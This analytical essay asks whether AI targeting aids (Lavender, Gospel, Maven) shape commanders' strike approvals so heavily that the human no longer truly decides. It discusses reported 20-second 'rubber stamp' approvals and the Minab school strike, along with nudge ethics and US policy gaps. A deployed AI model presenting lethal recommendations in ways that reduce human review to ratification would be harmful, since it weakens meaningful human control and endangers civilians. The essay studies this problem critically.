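# Whether Choice Architecture Undermines Human Authorship of a Lethal Decision

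## How a targeting aid arranges a commander's choice

A targeting aid is software that selects, ranks, labels or scores possible targets for a person who then decides whether to strike. Military writers usually class it as an "AI decision support system". Journalists have reported its use in Gaza, and US commanders have confirmed using AI tools in the 2026 war with Iran. In both cases the armed forces answer criticism by pointing out that a person approves each strike. That person is the author of the decision if it comes from her own judgment of the reasons for and against it. Whether it does depends in part on how the software arranged the choice.

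Behavioural scientists call the way options are presented to a chooser "choice architecture", a phrase that comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. Their 2008 book *Nudge* defines a nudge as any feature of that presentation that predictably shifts choices while leaving the options and incentives largely unchanged.

### Aids and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross definition used in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024). Some missiles that home in on enemy radar have worked this way for decades. A targeting aid delivers information or a recommendation and cannot fire by itself. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026)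 distinguishes such aids from autonomous weapons on the grounds that they are designed to let a person accept, revise or reject what they deliver. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, made a similar distinction for the military news site Task & Purpose, between AI that supports the kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to hitting it) and AI that controls it.

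US rules have largely followed that line. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 limits autonomous weapons, and the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend it to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change".

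Here "aid" refers to the software's function and doesn't imply that the software is beneficial. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that "support", "aid" and "assist" all suggest a stronger human role, while in many instances the software appears to diminish it.

### From sensor data to approval

Militaries used software in targeting long before machine learning. The older programs followed fixed rules, such as a formula that gives an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, so the same input always gave the same answer. Newer aids learn statistical patterns from large datasets, and people often find it hard to trace how an input led to an output.

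A nomination, a possible target that the aid puts before the commander, starts as raw sensor data. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, MetaConstellation, from the US software company Palantir. It takes in satellite images, radar, acoustic detections, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Vision models detect and track vehicles, buildings and changes in terrain, and language models search text for hostile actors, locations and signs of intent. Software of this kind can then link separate detections to one place or person, so that a photographed lorry and an intercepted call become a single entry.

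A targeting aid gives the entry a category or a score and adds it to a list if it passes some cut-off. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the next step in a video that Palantir posted in March 2026. He showed the company's Maven Smart System identifying possible targets and moving them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider, according to KTVZ, an Oregon broadcaster. He said the same work had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections by hand.

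Nadibaidze and colleagues list designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving among the stages of targeting. Officers at different levels of command share this work, and software can assist with any of it. The American colonel John Boyd divided a military decision into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Wood and colleagues place the basic work of decision aids in the first two, where software turns raw intelligence into a coherent picture. An aid that generates and ranks courses of action also assists with the third step, deciding.

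### Five features of the arrangement

In an invented case, a targeting aid screens 400 sites in a district, drops 388 and ranks the other 12. It also gives each of the 12 a category, such as "weapons store" or "command post", and a score out of 100. The commander sees them one at a time, in order of rank, and has 90 seconds to approve or reject each. The list takes her 18 minutes. Reviewing all 400 sites at the same pace would take 10 hours, and saving that time is much of the reason for having the aid.

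Five features of the choice a targeting aid presents can affect what the commander decides: which candidate targets the aid keeps, their order, their labels and scores, the default action, and the time allowed.

The commander can reject a site that the aid wrongly keeps, because it is in front of her, but she will not notice one that it wrongly drops unless she asks to see the other 388. The dropped site might be a bridge whose loss would have served the same military purpose at less risk to civilians. Somebody also chose the cut-off, and a slightly lower one might have given her 30 sites.

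A targeting aid needs a criterion to rank sites, and several are reasonable: how likely a site is to be military, how much its loss would hurt the enemy, and how soon the chance to hit it will pass. Each criterion could put a different site at the top of the same list of twelve. The order also determines which sites the commander examines while she is fresh and which she reaches after 15 minutes of similar decisions.

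A label such as "weapons store" is an inference, and it looks the same on the screen whether it rests on last week's drone footage or a ten-year-old database entry. Scores can also be ambiguous. If a score of 90 means a 90 per cent chance that the label is right, all twelve sites have that score, and errors are independent, there is about a 72 per cent chance that the list contains at least one wrong label (1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72). If the score only measures how closely a site resembles military sites in the training data, it doesn't give the commander an error rate. Wood and colleagues warn that the way an aid presents its recommendations may dispose people to accept them even when the whole decision rests with a human.

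The default is what happens if the commander does nothing. In the example, the nomination lapses after 90 seconds, but a designer could have made it go forward unless she objected, with the same sites, scores and time limit. Institutions also create defaults, which may differ from the one on the screen. Amoroso and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, observe that an operator who overrides the software takes the blame if the override goes wrong, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software. Approving is then safer for the operator's career, even when the interface requires a deliberate act to approve.

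Amoroso and colleagues separate inherent scarcity of time from induced scarcity. Their example of the first is nuclear early warning, where less than thirty minutes usually pass between a missile's launch and impact. They doubt that fast software saves time even there, because people must check an alarm before acting on it, and checking can take up whatever time the software saved. Scarcity is induced when superiors expect people to keep pace with the machine. The commander's 90 seconds would be induced scarcity if nothing about the sites themselves required a decision that morning. The time for each site also depends on the cut-off. If the aid had kept 54 sites and the session had still lasted eighteen minutes, she would have had 20 seconds for each.

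### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The best-known account of a targeting aid in war also gives a figure of twenty seconds. It comes from investigations that the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published in 2023 and 2024 into software the Israeli military used in Gaza after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. One system, Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures as targets, using drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data. Another, Lavender, proposes people. Wood and colleagues describe it as a database that combines call and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score for each person. It ranks people by score and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action.

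The magazines reported that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, long enough to check that the person was male. According to the reports, the system erred in roughly 10 per cent of cases, including people with a loose connection to militant groups or none. At that rate, about 3,700 people on the list would have been wrongly marked, though this is not an estimate of deaths, since a mark did not by itself mean a strike.

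Sources also described pressure to work quickly. Automation had taken the targeting division "from 50 targets a year to 100 targets a day", and one person there compared the work to a factory and said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Amoroso and colleagues use this as their example of induced scarcity. They conclude that the reported practice does not meet the legal duty to take precautions in attack.

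That conclusion depends on the accuracy of reporting that relies on anonymous sources inside the Israeli military. Wood and colleagues note that public information about Lavender comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Nadibaidze and colleagues say more generally that an aid's precise role in a particular use of force is difficult to identify without privileged access. According to Wood and colleagues, Israel replies that a human operator must always approve any lethal or destructive action, and that the software is little more than a glorified Excel sheet. Neither point directly contradicts the sources, since an officer can give the required approval in 20 seconds and a spreadsheet can filter, rank and score.

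### The war with Iran and the Minab school

US officials have been fairly open that AI is used in targeting. Newswav carried a report that the United States had acknowledged AI's help in a series of air strikes, including attacks on militias in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. During the Iran war, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said in a video statement that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift vast amounts of data in seconds, but that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate hearing that AI gave an advantage in "targeting cycles" (Good Morning America, 2026).

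The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the military planned thousands of bombings in Iran using software from the AI company Anthropic paired with Maven. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* relayed that report and found that senior members of the House Armed Services Committee lacked a clear picture of what the military was doing. Cooper's assurance settles who acts last, but not how the software filters candidates, what it shows about each one or how much time an officer has to review them.

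The strike that has drawn most of the attention was a US attack on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, which hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cited UN and Iranian officials as saying that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under twelve. Later counts differ, and a UN mission put the number at 157. The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, it was inside the compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

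The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike, but it had released no results when The Jerusalem Post published *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The public knows of the findings through officials who spoke to US reporters in September. According to 凤凰网's Chinese summary of that reporting, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), the military had identified the site as a military facility years before the strike. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson answered that the company was not responsible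 for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

AI's role in the strike is disputed. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a partisan newsletter, overstates the findings. The Bloomberg investigation it summarises lists overreliance on AI as one contributing cause, alongside flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. Both statements may be true, but until the Pentagon publishes its inquiry, outsiders cannot tell what the approving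 officer saw about the site or how long they had to question it.

### The hearing of September 2026

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a human rights body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) on 16 September 2026. The Commission's notice listed among its concerns the erosion of meaningful human control, the standard that people must have real and not merely nominal control over the use of force. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an applied ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can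 authenticate, critics warn*.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, lists three kinds of decision into which militaries are bringing AI: choosing targets, choosing what force to use, and weighing likely civilian harm. When software helps weigh civilian harm, it goes beyond finding targets and becomes part of the commander's judgment about them.

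A joint statement from Amnesty International USA, entered into the hearing's record, rejects the premise that "technical or functional fixes", including a "purported 'human in the loop'", can at present prevent the lethal consequences of AI-accelerated kill chains. This goes further than the warning Oliverio reported, that approval may not be enough. Under that warning, an armed force could still try to improve approval by allowing more time for each nomination or showing the date of the evidence beside each label. The joint statement holds that such changes would, for now, help to normalise the practice.

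## What it means to be the author of a decision

Authorship, as defined above, requires a commander to judge the reasons for a strike herself. If she formally approves what other people or the software have already settled, without adding any judgment of her own, she only ratifies the decision. An observer may be unable to tell which she did. Suppose two officers each spend 60 seconds approving the same "weapons store" from a list of twelve nominations, and the log records their approvals identically. One officer checks the label against the photograph, notices a market across the road and concludes that a night strike would spare the shoppers. The other sees a score of 94 and approves the strike without considering anything else.

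Agreeing with the aid does not necessarily mean ratifying its choices. An officer who examines twelve sites and finds all twelve sound has made twelve judgments. An officer can also judge badly and still be the author of the decision. Cases involving false information are harder. If the officer who approved the Minab strike weighed the information in the file, that officer was the author of a decision to hit a military building, but not of a decision to hit a school.

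### Cause, authority, answerability and control

A commander who mistypes a grid reference and destroys a house has caused its destruction without deciding on it. If she instead weighs the case for a strike and orders it, but the bomb fails to explode, she is the author of that decision even though she caused no destruction.

Rank and procedure determine who has the authority to approve. The source who described 20-second approvals of Lavender's targets had the authority to approve a bombing, but by that account the approvals were close to pure ratification.

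A person can be legally answerable without having made any decision. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander may be liable for her subordinates' crimes if she should have known of them and failed to act. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026) quotes a US defence official who said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This identifies whom a court could hold responsible, but leaves open whether that person exercised any judgment.

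Control is the power to steer or stop what happens. An operator with an abort switch has some control over a missile in flight, even if he knows nothing about the target, while the officer who chose the target after careful thought may have none. US policy has distinguished this kind of control from judgment. Writing about an earlier version of the Pentagon's rules, the Congressional Research Service (2019) explained that "human judgment over the use of force" meant human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it.

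### What makes a decision one's own

Philosophers usually discuss ownership of decisions as a question of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes autonomy from freedom, which concerns the ability to act without constraint. Autonomy concerns whether the desires and values behind the act are the person's own. A commander whom nobody prevents from rejecting a nomination is free in that respect, but whether her approval is autonomous depends on whether the desires and values that led her to give it are her own.

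Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* explains free will in terms of the structure of a person's desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A higher-order desire is about other desires. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving. If he takes the drug because of the craving, he acts on a desire that he has not made his own. On this view, a person acts of her own free will when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. In Gerald Dworkin's related account, an autonomous person reflects critically on her desires and can accept them or try to change them, without other people manipulating that reflection.

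The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several objections to the idea that a desire is a person's own when she identifies with it. "Identifying" might only mean acknowledging the desire, which even an addict can do, or it might mean approving of it, which is too strict because people dislike many traits that are still their own. The idea may also lead to a regress, because if a first-order desire needs the support of a second-order desire, the second-order desire seems to need the support of a third. And whoever manipulates a person's desires may also manipulate her reflection on them. Defenders reply by adding conditions on how the person reflects or how she came to have the desires.

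Targeting raises a further difficulty because a decision aid mostly affects what a commander believes and which options she sees. She may wholeheartedly endorse her wish to destroy weapons stores and still bomb a bakery because of a wrong label. She may also endorse her habit of trusting the aid, so that every 20-second approval comes from a disposition she is glad to have. That endorsement makes the policy of trusting the aid hers, but it doesn't show that she judged any particular strike.

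John Doris's account in *Talking to Our Selves* (2015) requires less reflection. He argues that a person directs her own behaviour when it expresses her values, even if she cannot say accurately what moved her. He is responding to psychological findings, including effects of ballot order on votes, that suggest accurate self-knowledge is rare. His account works well for quick decisions that come from practice. An officer who rejects a site beside a clinic at a glance may be expressing years of concern for civilians. The account is harder to apply when officers approve everything. If a cautious officer and a reckless one both approve all twelve nominations in 20 seconds each, it is hard to see what the approvals express about either of them.

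Other philosophers, including Bernard Berofsky, identify autonomy with a set of competences, above all the capacity to respond to good reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza build a theory of moral responsibility on a similar idea, and Joseph Raz adds that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of options. Authorship is related to these views but requires more than a capacity. The officer who pressed the button at a score of 94 was able to weigh reasons but didn't. An author has to use that ability on the decision in question, though she may do so quickly and with evidence that other people gathered.

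### The argument against the commander

Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, an essay in the Stanford International Policy Review, supplies the materials for a direct argument that the commander is not the author. Its author holds that people cannot claim a decision as their own if the reasoning is not theirs, and that "losing control over choice architecture means losing control over reasoning itself". Set out in steps, the argument runs:

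1. A decision is a person's own only if the reasoning behind it is her own.
2. Whoever controls the choice architecture controls the reasoning of the person who chooses.
3. The targeting aid controls the commander's choice architecture.
4. So the decision to strike is not the commander's own.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that reasoning controlled by something else is not one's own. All three premises are open to dispute.

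On a demanding reading, Premise 1 requires the commander to have produced the reasoning herself. Hardly any decision in a modern headquarters would belong to anyone on this reading, since commanders rely on analysts, lawyers and weather forecasters. A looser reading requires only that she examined and accepted the reasoning, whoever produced it. This is much more plausible, but it allows her to own a decision that began as a machine's recommendation. Doris could reject even the looser reading, because a decision might express the commander's values without her having examined the reasoning.

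Premise 2 is the most doubtful. In the invented case from the previous section, the aid dropped 388 of 400 sites and so determined which twelve the commander could consider, but it did not determine her verdict on any of them. Amoroso and colleagues give reasons to think an aid's influence goes further. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people build the best story they can from the information they have and treat missing information as if it did not exist. They also suggest that a recommendation works as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust their judgment too little. These mechanisms may help explain why people conform to an aid's advice, but a tendency to conform is weaker than control.

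The argument needs "control" to mean the same thing throughout, but the word has two meanings here. If it means deciding what a person gets to think about, premise 2 is close to true, but a teacher who sets an essay question controls her students' reasoning in that sense, and the essays are still theirs. If it means determining what a person concludes, control would defeat ownership, but choice architecture seldom has that much power.

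Whether premise 3 holds depends on the case. An engineer may have set the cut-off and a superior the time limit, in which case the software only carries out their choices. The commander may also have helped shape the options. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical analyst who learns that a target is about to move and tells the aid to produce new strike options using only aircraft and weapons already in the area. The aid returns a plan with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of civilian harm, which the officers and a military lawyer then weigh. The people in that case set some of the terms of their own choice, unlike an officer who receives a finished list with a countdown.

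The essay is more cautious than the numbered argument. Its author places human and machine reasoning on a spectrum and accepts that oversight is plausible when people have sources of information independent of the machine's. At Minab, the US analysts' record from 2019 was such a source, but it was kept in a separate system. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than its fourth line: a commander's share in the decision shrinks as the aid settles more and as she can check less by other means.

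### For whose sake the commander must judge

When a supermarket puts fruit at eye level to change what people buy, critics usually object on the shopper's behalf. Autonomy is a barrier to paternalism, and respecting it means letting a person run her own life and, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, "absorb the costs and benefits" of her choices. But when a commander orders a mistaken strike, the people under the bomb suffer the main harm. She has some stake in being the author of the decision, since she may have to live with a killing she never really considered, but they have a much larger one.

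A shopper can pick a yoghurt because it was nearest, but a choice that may kill people calls for more evidence and more thought. The change of beneficiary also alters the kind of standard that applies, not only how demanding it is.

A shopper who tells a shop to send whatever it recommends each week gives up some choice over her groceries, but this wrongs nobody because the choice was hers to waive. A commander who follows whatever a decision aid recommends gives up something that was not hers to give, because her judgment protected other people, who did not consent to losing that protection.

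The content of the judgment matters as well. A shopper who knows that sugar is bad for her and doesn't care is still autonomous. A commander who wholeheartedly endorses her indifference to civilians might meet Frankfurt's standard, but her owning the decision does not protect the civilians. If her judgment is required for their sake, it has to take account of the reasons their lives provide. This favours the reasons-based account over endorsement, and it means authorship alone cannot make a strike acceptable.

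Defending authorship on these grounds is harder when a decision aid makes fewer mistakes than human judgment. A commander who judges each case herself might wrongly approve 4 strikes in 100, while one who simply follows a good aid might wrongly approve 2. Civilians who care only about surviving would want her to follow the aid. Amoroso and colleagues name three roles for a human in the use of weapons: to catch the system's failures, to be someone who can be held accountable, and to exercise moral agency. In this hypothetical case, the first role is a reason for her not to judge alone. The other two still apply despite the aid's lower error rate, but they rest on a more contested claim, that people are owed a human being's consideration before they are killed even when it makes their deaths no less likely.

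### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, developed the idea of meaningful human control in debates about autonomous weapons, and by 2013 was contrasting it with perfunctory control. The International Committee of the Red Cross avoided the phrase in its 2021 position paper but described a similar requirement that people be able to assess whether a weapon's operation is confined to legitimate military targets, and to intervene if it is not. Meeting that requirement calls for limits on how long, over how wide an area and on what scale the weapon operates.

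Amoroso and colleagues extend the requirement to targeting aids, where the main danger is a distorted picture of the situation. They require that decision-makers be able to check whether the aid's detections are correct, form considered judgments about its recommendations, evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter its information and advice. They propose interfaces that slow people down at high-stakes points, a clear division of responsibility that includes designers, and training in "reflective skepticism".

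The commander with 90 seconds and an undated "weapons store" label does not meet the first part of the condition, because she cannot tell whether the label is true. It is less clear how the condition applies to the 388 sites the aid dropped. She can filter only what reaches her, unless "checking what the aid detected" also covers checking its classification of those sites as being of no interest.

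Even full compliance with the condition would not guarantee authorship, because extended control gives an officer the opportunity to judge but does not ensure that she uses it. With an afternoon to spare and fresh drone footage, she could still approve the list without reading it.

### The gap in Directive 3000.09

The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), uses different words. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its glossary defines "operator" and "target selection" but not "appropriate levels" or "human judgment".

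The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover a stand-alone aid that produces a list of nominations. This limits the usefulness of the phrase, which otherwise looks promising because authorship is a matter of judgment. The directive does apply if the same functions are part of a weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon may identify possible targets, cue them to an operator and prioritise those already selected, provided that the operator keeps control over the decision to select. The text does not specify how much the operator must know or how much time she must have. It also defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement", which is close to what an aid does when it nominates targets.

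The excluded aids are still subject to the law of war, which applies to any strike, and to the Pentagon's 2020 AI ethics principles, which the directive restates and which call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in the use of AI. But they are exempt from the directive's specific requirements, including realistic operational testing and data sources that the relevant staff can audit. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this gap to a mistaken presumption that software preserves human judgment as long as it influences the use of force but doesn't carry it out. They would amend the directive to name an accountable individual for each engagement and to require careful human review of every AI-generated target. Naming an individual ensures that someone is answerable, but only the review bears on authorship, and only if the reviewer has the time and information to do it.

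The wording quoted here dates from 25 January 2023 and may change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and ordered yearly reviews after that. The clause calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" but does not mention human judgment. That month Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would offset the risks if a revision curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgment over force. His letter also raised the prospect of compressed testing (Gallego, 2026).

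Congress could close part of the gap by statute. According to NOTUS, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That would extend the directive's standard from weapons to planning, where targeting aids operate. But like the directive, the bill doesn't say what such judgment involves, so an officer who spent 20 seconds on a nomination could claim to have met the standard.

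## Whether framing bypasses the commander's reason

An influence bypasses a person's reason when it changes her choice without engaging her capacity to respond to reasons. If the rank or label on a nomination works this way, a commander might approve a strike and sincerely but wrongly believe that she had judged it. Philosophers have mostly discussed bypassing in milder cases, such as pension schemes and cafeteria counters.

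### Which parts of the list are nudges

Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as a feature of choice architecture that predictably shifts choices while leaving options and incentives largely unchanged, a definition that *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* calls canonical. They add that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid. Familiar examples are a rule that makes people organ donors unless they opt out, a reminder to see the dentist, and healthy food placed at eye level.

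The hypothetical commander described earlier has 90 seconds for each of twelve sites. The order of the sites, their labels and the default action can all be nudges, since she remains free to reject any site. Removing the other 388 sites fits the definition of a nudge poorly, because she cannot approve a site she never sees. Fear of blame for overriding the software is an incentive, so it isn't a nudge. The time limit favours neither approval nor rejection, though it may make her rely more on the features that favour one.

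### Pushing without persuading

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made an influential objection to nudges in a 2010 paper, which *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins 2018) quotes at length. They accept that a nudge hardly affects a person's freedom, if freedom means the range of alternatives open to her. But they argue that pushing her by means other than rational persuasion reduces her autonomy, by which they mean people's control over "their own evaluations and deliberation". Her action then partly reflects the tactics of whoever arranged the choice.

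Hausman and Welch compare a seat-belt law with an imaginary subliminal television message that makes people brush their teeth. The law leaves a reluctant driver with fewer attractive options, but she knows about it and decides to comply, whereas the viewer makes no comparable decision about brushing his teeth. They therefore find the message more worrying than the law, even though it threatens nobody with a fine. In another passage, which Gingerich (2015) quotes, they argue that attempts to undermine a person's control over her deliberation are, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty as open coercion.

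A commander whose superior orders her to strike the third site on the list knows where the pressure comes from and can object to it. If a red border around that site makes her more likely to approve the strike, she may not know that the border is influencing her, and so may not think to object.

Hausman and Welch do not condemn every nudge. A cooling-off period counters hasty decisions without favouring any option, and a targeting aid could similarly keep the approve button inactive for the first 30 seconds. They also treat shaping as worse when it distorts deliberation more than the alternative would have, which matters here because even a list in random order would influence the commander. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, observes that paternalistic nudges correct flaws in deliberation by relying on the mechanisms that cause them. For example,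 a designer might move doubtful sites to the bottom of the list because officers approve fewer sites there. This may save lives, but it does not improve the officers' judgment of those sites.

The objection depends on a clear distinction between persuading and pushing. A commander can treat a site's high rank on a list as a reason to think that the site is military, even though the ranking is not an argument. Hausman and Welch themselves allow that attempts at rational persuasion may succeed because of a soft smile or an air of authority. They say that persuading and pushing still differ greatly in aim, but the designer's aim does not establish what happens in the commander's mind.

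### Resisting a recommendation in 90 seconds

One way to make the worry more precise is to ask how easily the person could have gone against the influence. Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, argues that an influence preserves freedom of choice only if it leaves the options intact and the person could easily avoid doing what it pushes her to do, should she not want to do it. By "easily" he means with little effort. He sets three conditions:

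1. She has the capacity to become aware of the pressure.
2. She has the capacity to inhibit the response that the pressure triggers.
3. Neither the influence nor her circumstances significantly undermine the relatively effortless use of those capacities.

On the first condition, Saghai draws on psychological research suggesting that people unconsciously monitor their own responses and become alert when a response conflicts with their aims. They are more likely to notice a conflict if they already have settled goals or beliefs. A commander who remembers a clinic on a certain street may sense that something is wrong when the screen shows a "weapons store" there. An officer who has never studied the district has no such memory to check the label against. If the label also fits what she expected to find, it will feel right and she will tend not to scrutinise it.

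Inhibition, the second condition, includes stopping a spontaneous inference as well as resisting a temptation. The commander might catch herself moving from "it scored 94" to "it is a weapons store" and look at the photograph before going further. Trained officers presumably have this capacity.

The third condition is the hardest for her to meet. Saghai lists time pressure, stress, submission to perceived authority, fatigue, anxiety, cognitive load and distraction as the main things that weaken the two capacities. A commander approving strikes in wartime could face all of them by the twelfth site, and she may see the aid as having some authority because her headquarters adopted it. In 90 seconds she can compare a label with a photograph, but she probably cannot reach the analyst who wrote the underlying report.

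Saghai doesn't say how many seconds a person needs to resist an influence. For policies that affect a group, he judges resistibility by what its average member can do, and he notes that mathematicians resist misleading statistics more easily than other people. Officers who have practised with an aid's errors might likewise resist a recommendation that a newcomer would accept. Only tests on officers could show whether 90 seconds is enough time for them to resist.

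He uses the term "behavioural prod" for an influence that keeps the options open but is hard to resist. The same ranked list could be a nudge for a commander with an afternoon to decide and a prod for one with 90 seconds. Misleading content can also turn a nudge into a prod, because people are less wary when they expect an authority to be truthful. If the aid displays a ten-year-old database entry as current, the commander's confidence in her own side's intelligence makes the error harder to resist.

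Saghai's test has a gap that matters a good deal for targeting. The test is whether the person could easily refuse if she did not want to go along, so it presupposes that she has some preference, goal or belief that bears on the choice. Where she has none and cannot derive one from what she already thinks, he says that the influence shapes her view from nothing and the test does not apply. A commander wants to hit military targets and spare civilians, but she cannot tell from those aims whether the seventh site is a bakery, so her first opinion about it may come from the aid. Such an influence is not a nudge in Saghai's sense, though he leaves open how controlling it is.

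Being able to resist an influence easily is also different from being the author of a decision. Saghai deliberately leaves autonomy out of his definition because he thinks autonomy may require more than freedom from control. An officer who could easily have rejected a site may approve it without thinking. Another may face pressure she could not easily resist and still approve a site because she examined the footage and found a rocket launcher in the yard.

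### Doris and the order of names on a ballot

According to *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, the debate has moved towards three conditions for an acceptable nudge: it must be easy to resist, transparent and rational. Rationality concerns the kind of mental process a nudge triggers, and the standard example of an apparently irrational process comes from voting.

Candidates at the top of a ballot paper gain a small advantage over those further down. Australians speak of the "donkey vote", in which people simply number the candidates from top to bottom, and one estimate put it at 0.7 per cent of all votes, enough to decide some seats. John Doris, whose account of agency as the expression of a person's values appeared in the previous section, uses ballot order to show how agency can fail. His argument runs roughly as follows:

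1. If the cause of a person's behaviour is something that she would not recognise as a reason for it, were she aware of it, that cause defeats her agency.
2. A candidate's place on the ballot causes some people to vote for that candidate.
3. Those voters would not recognise the candidate's place as a reason to vote for her.
4. So in those cases ballot order defeats the voters' agency.

Doris then argues that because psychologists have found many such influences, and people are seldom aware of them, it is often hard to be confident that an action was an exercise of agency. May (2018), in *A Limited Skeptical Threat*, replies that this debunking argument is broader than the science supports. The size of the ballot effect is one reason for caution, since it changes only a few votes in a hundred. But the effect is much stronger among voters who know little about the candidates, and a commander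 who first learns of a site when it appears on her screen is more like them than like a well-informed voter.

### Levy's reply

Neil Levy, a philosopher at Macquarie University and Oxford, rejects the idea that nudges bypass reasoning in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019). He first attacks Doris's test. What a person would accept as a reason depends on her own theory of how she thinks, and such theories are often wrong. Levy would examine the mental mechanism directly and ask what it does. His positive argument has three steps:

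1. A mechanism is a reasoning mechanism if its function is to respond to reasons in a way that reflects their actual force.
2. The mechanisms that most nudges engage have this function.
3. So most nudges engage reasoning and do not bypass it.

The argument depends mainly on its second step. Levy suggests that people treat the first name on a list, or the option already selected, as an implicit recommendation. Following a recommendation is often sensible, just as believing a competent person is. Ballot order misleads voters because it is set by lot or alphabetically, so no one is recommending anything. In his view, a false cue has led the voter's reasoning astray, much as a lie can lead sound reasoning astray.

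Levy applies the same idea to a study of lung specialists. In one group, 54 per cent said they would order a CT scan for a patient described to them. A second group read that a scan for the same patient had already been ordered but not yet performed, and 71 per cent let the order stand. The researchers attributed the difference to bias, since the clinical facts were the same. Levy answers that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs.

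This defence works for some defaults in targeting and fails for others. Suppose nominations go forward unless the commander objects. The default is evidence that a competent person thought the strike justified if an analyst set it after examining the site, but it carries no information about the site if a designer set it months earlier for every nomination. The two defaults may look identical on the screen, and a commander who gives both the same weight will be responding to a real reason only in the first case.

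Levy and Saghai also draw opposite conclusions from time pressure. People rely more on defaults and similar cues when they are tired or overloaded. Saghai thinks this makes the influence harder to resist. Levy replies that someone who temporarily cannot assess a claim for herself ought to give more weight to testimony, as she would on a subject she knew little about. Both can be right about the commander. With 90 seconds and a reliable aid, relying on the rank may be the most reasonable thing she can do, but she can do that without judging the strike. Levy's argument shows at most that the commander's trust in the aid responds to reasons, while authorship, as earlier sections defined it, requires her to judge the reasons for and against this particular killing.

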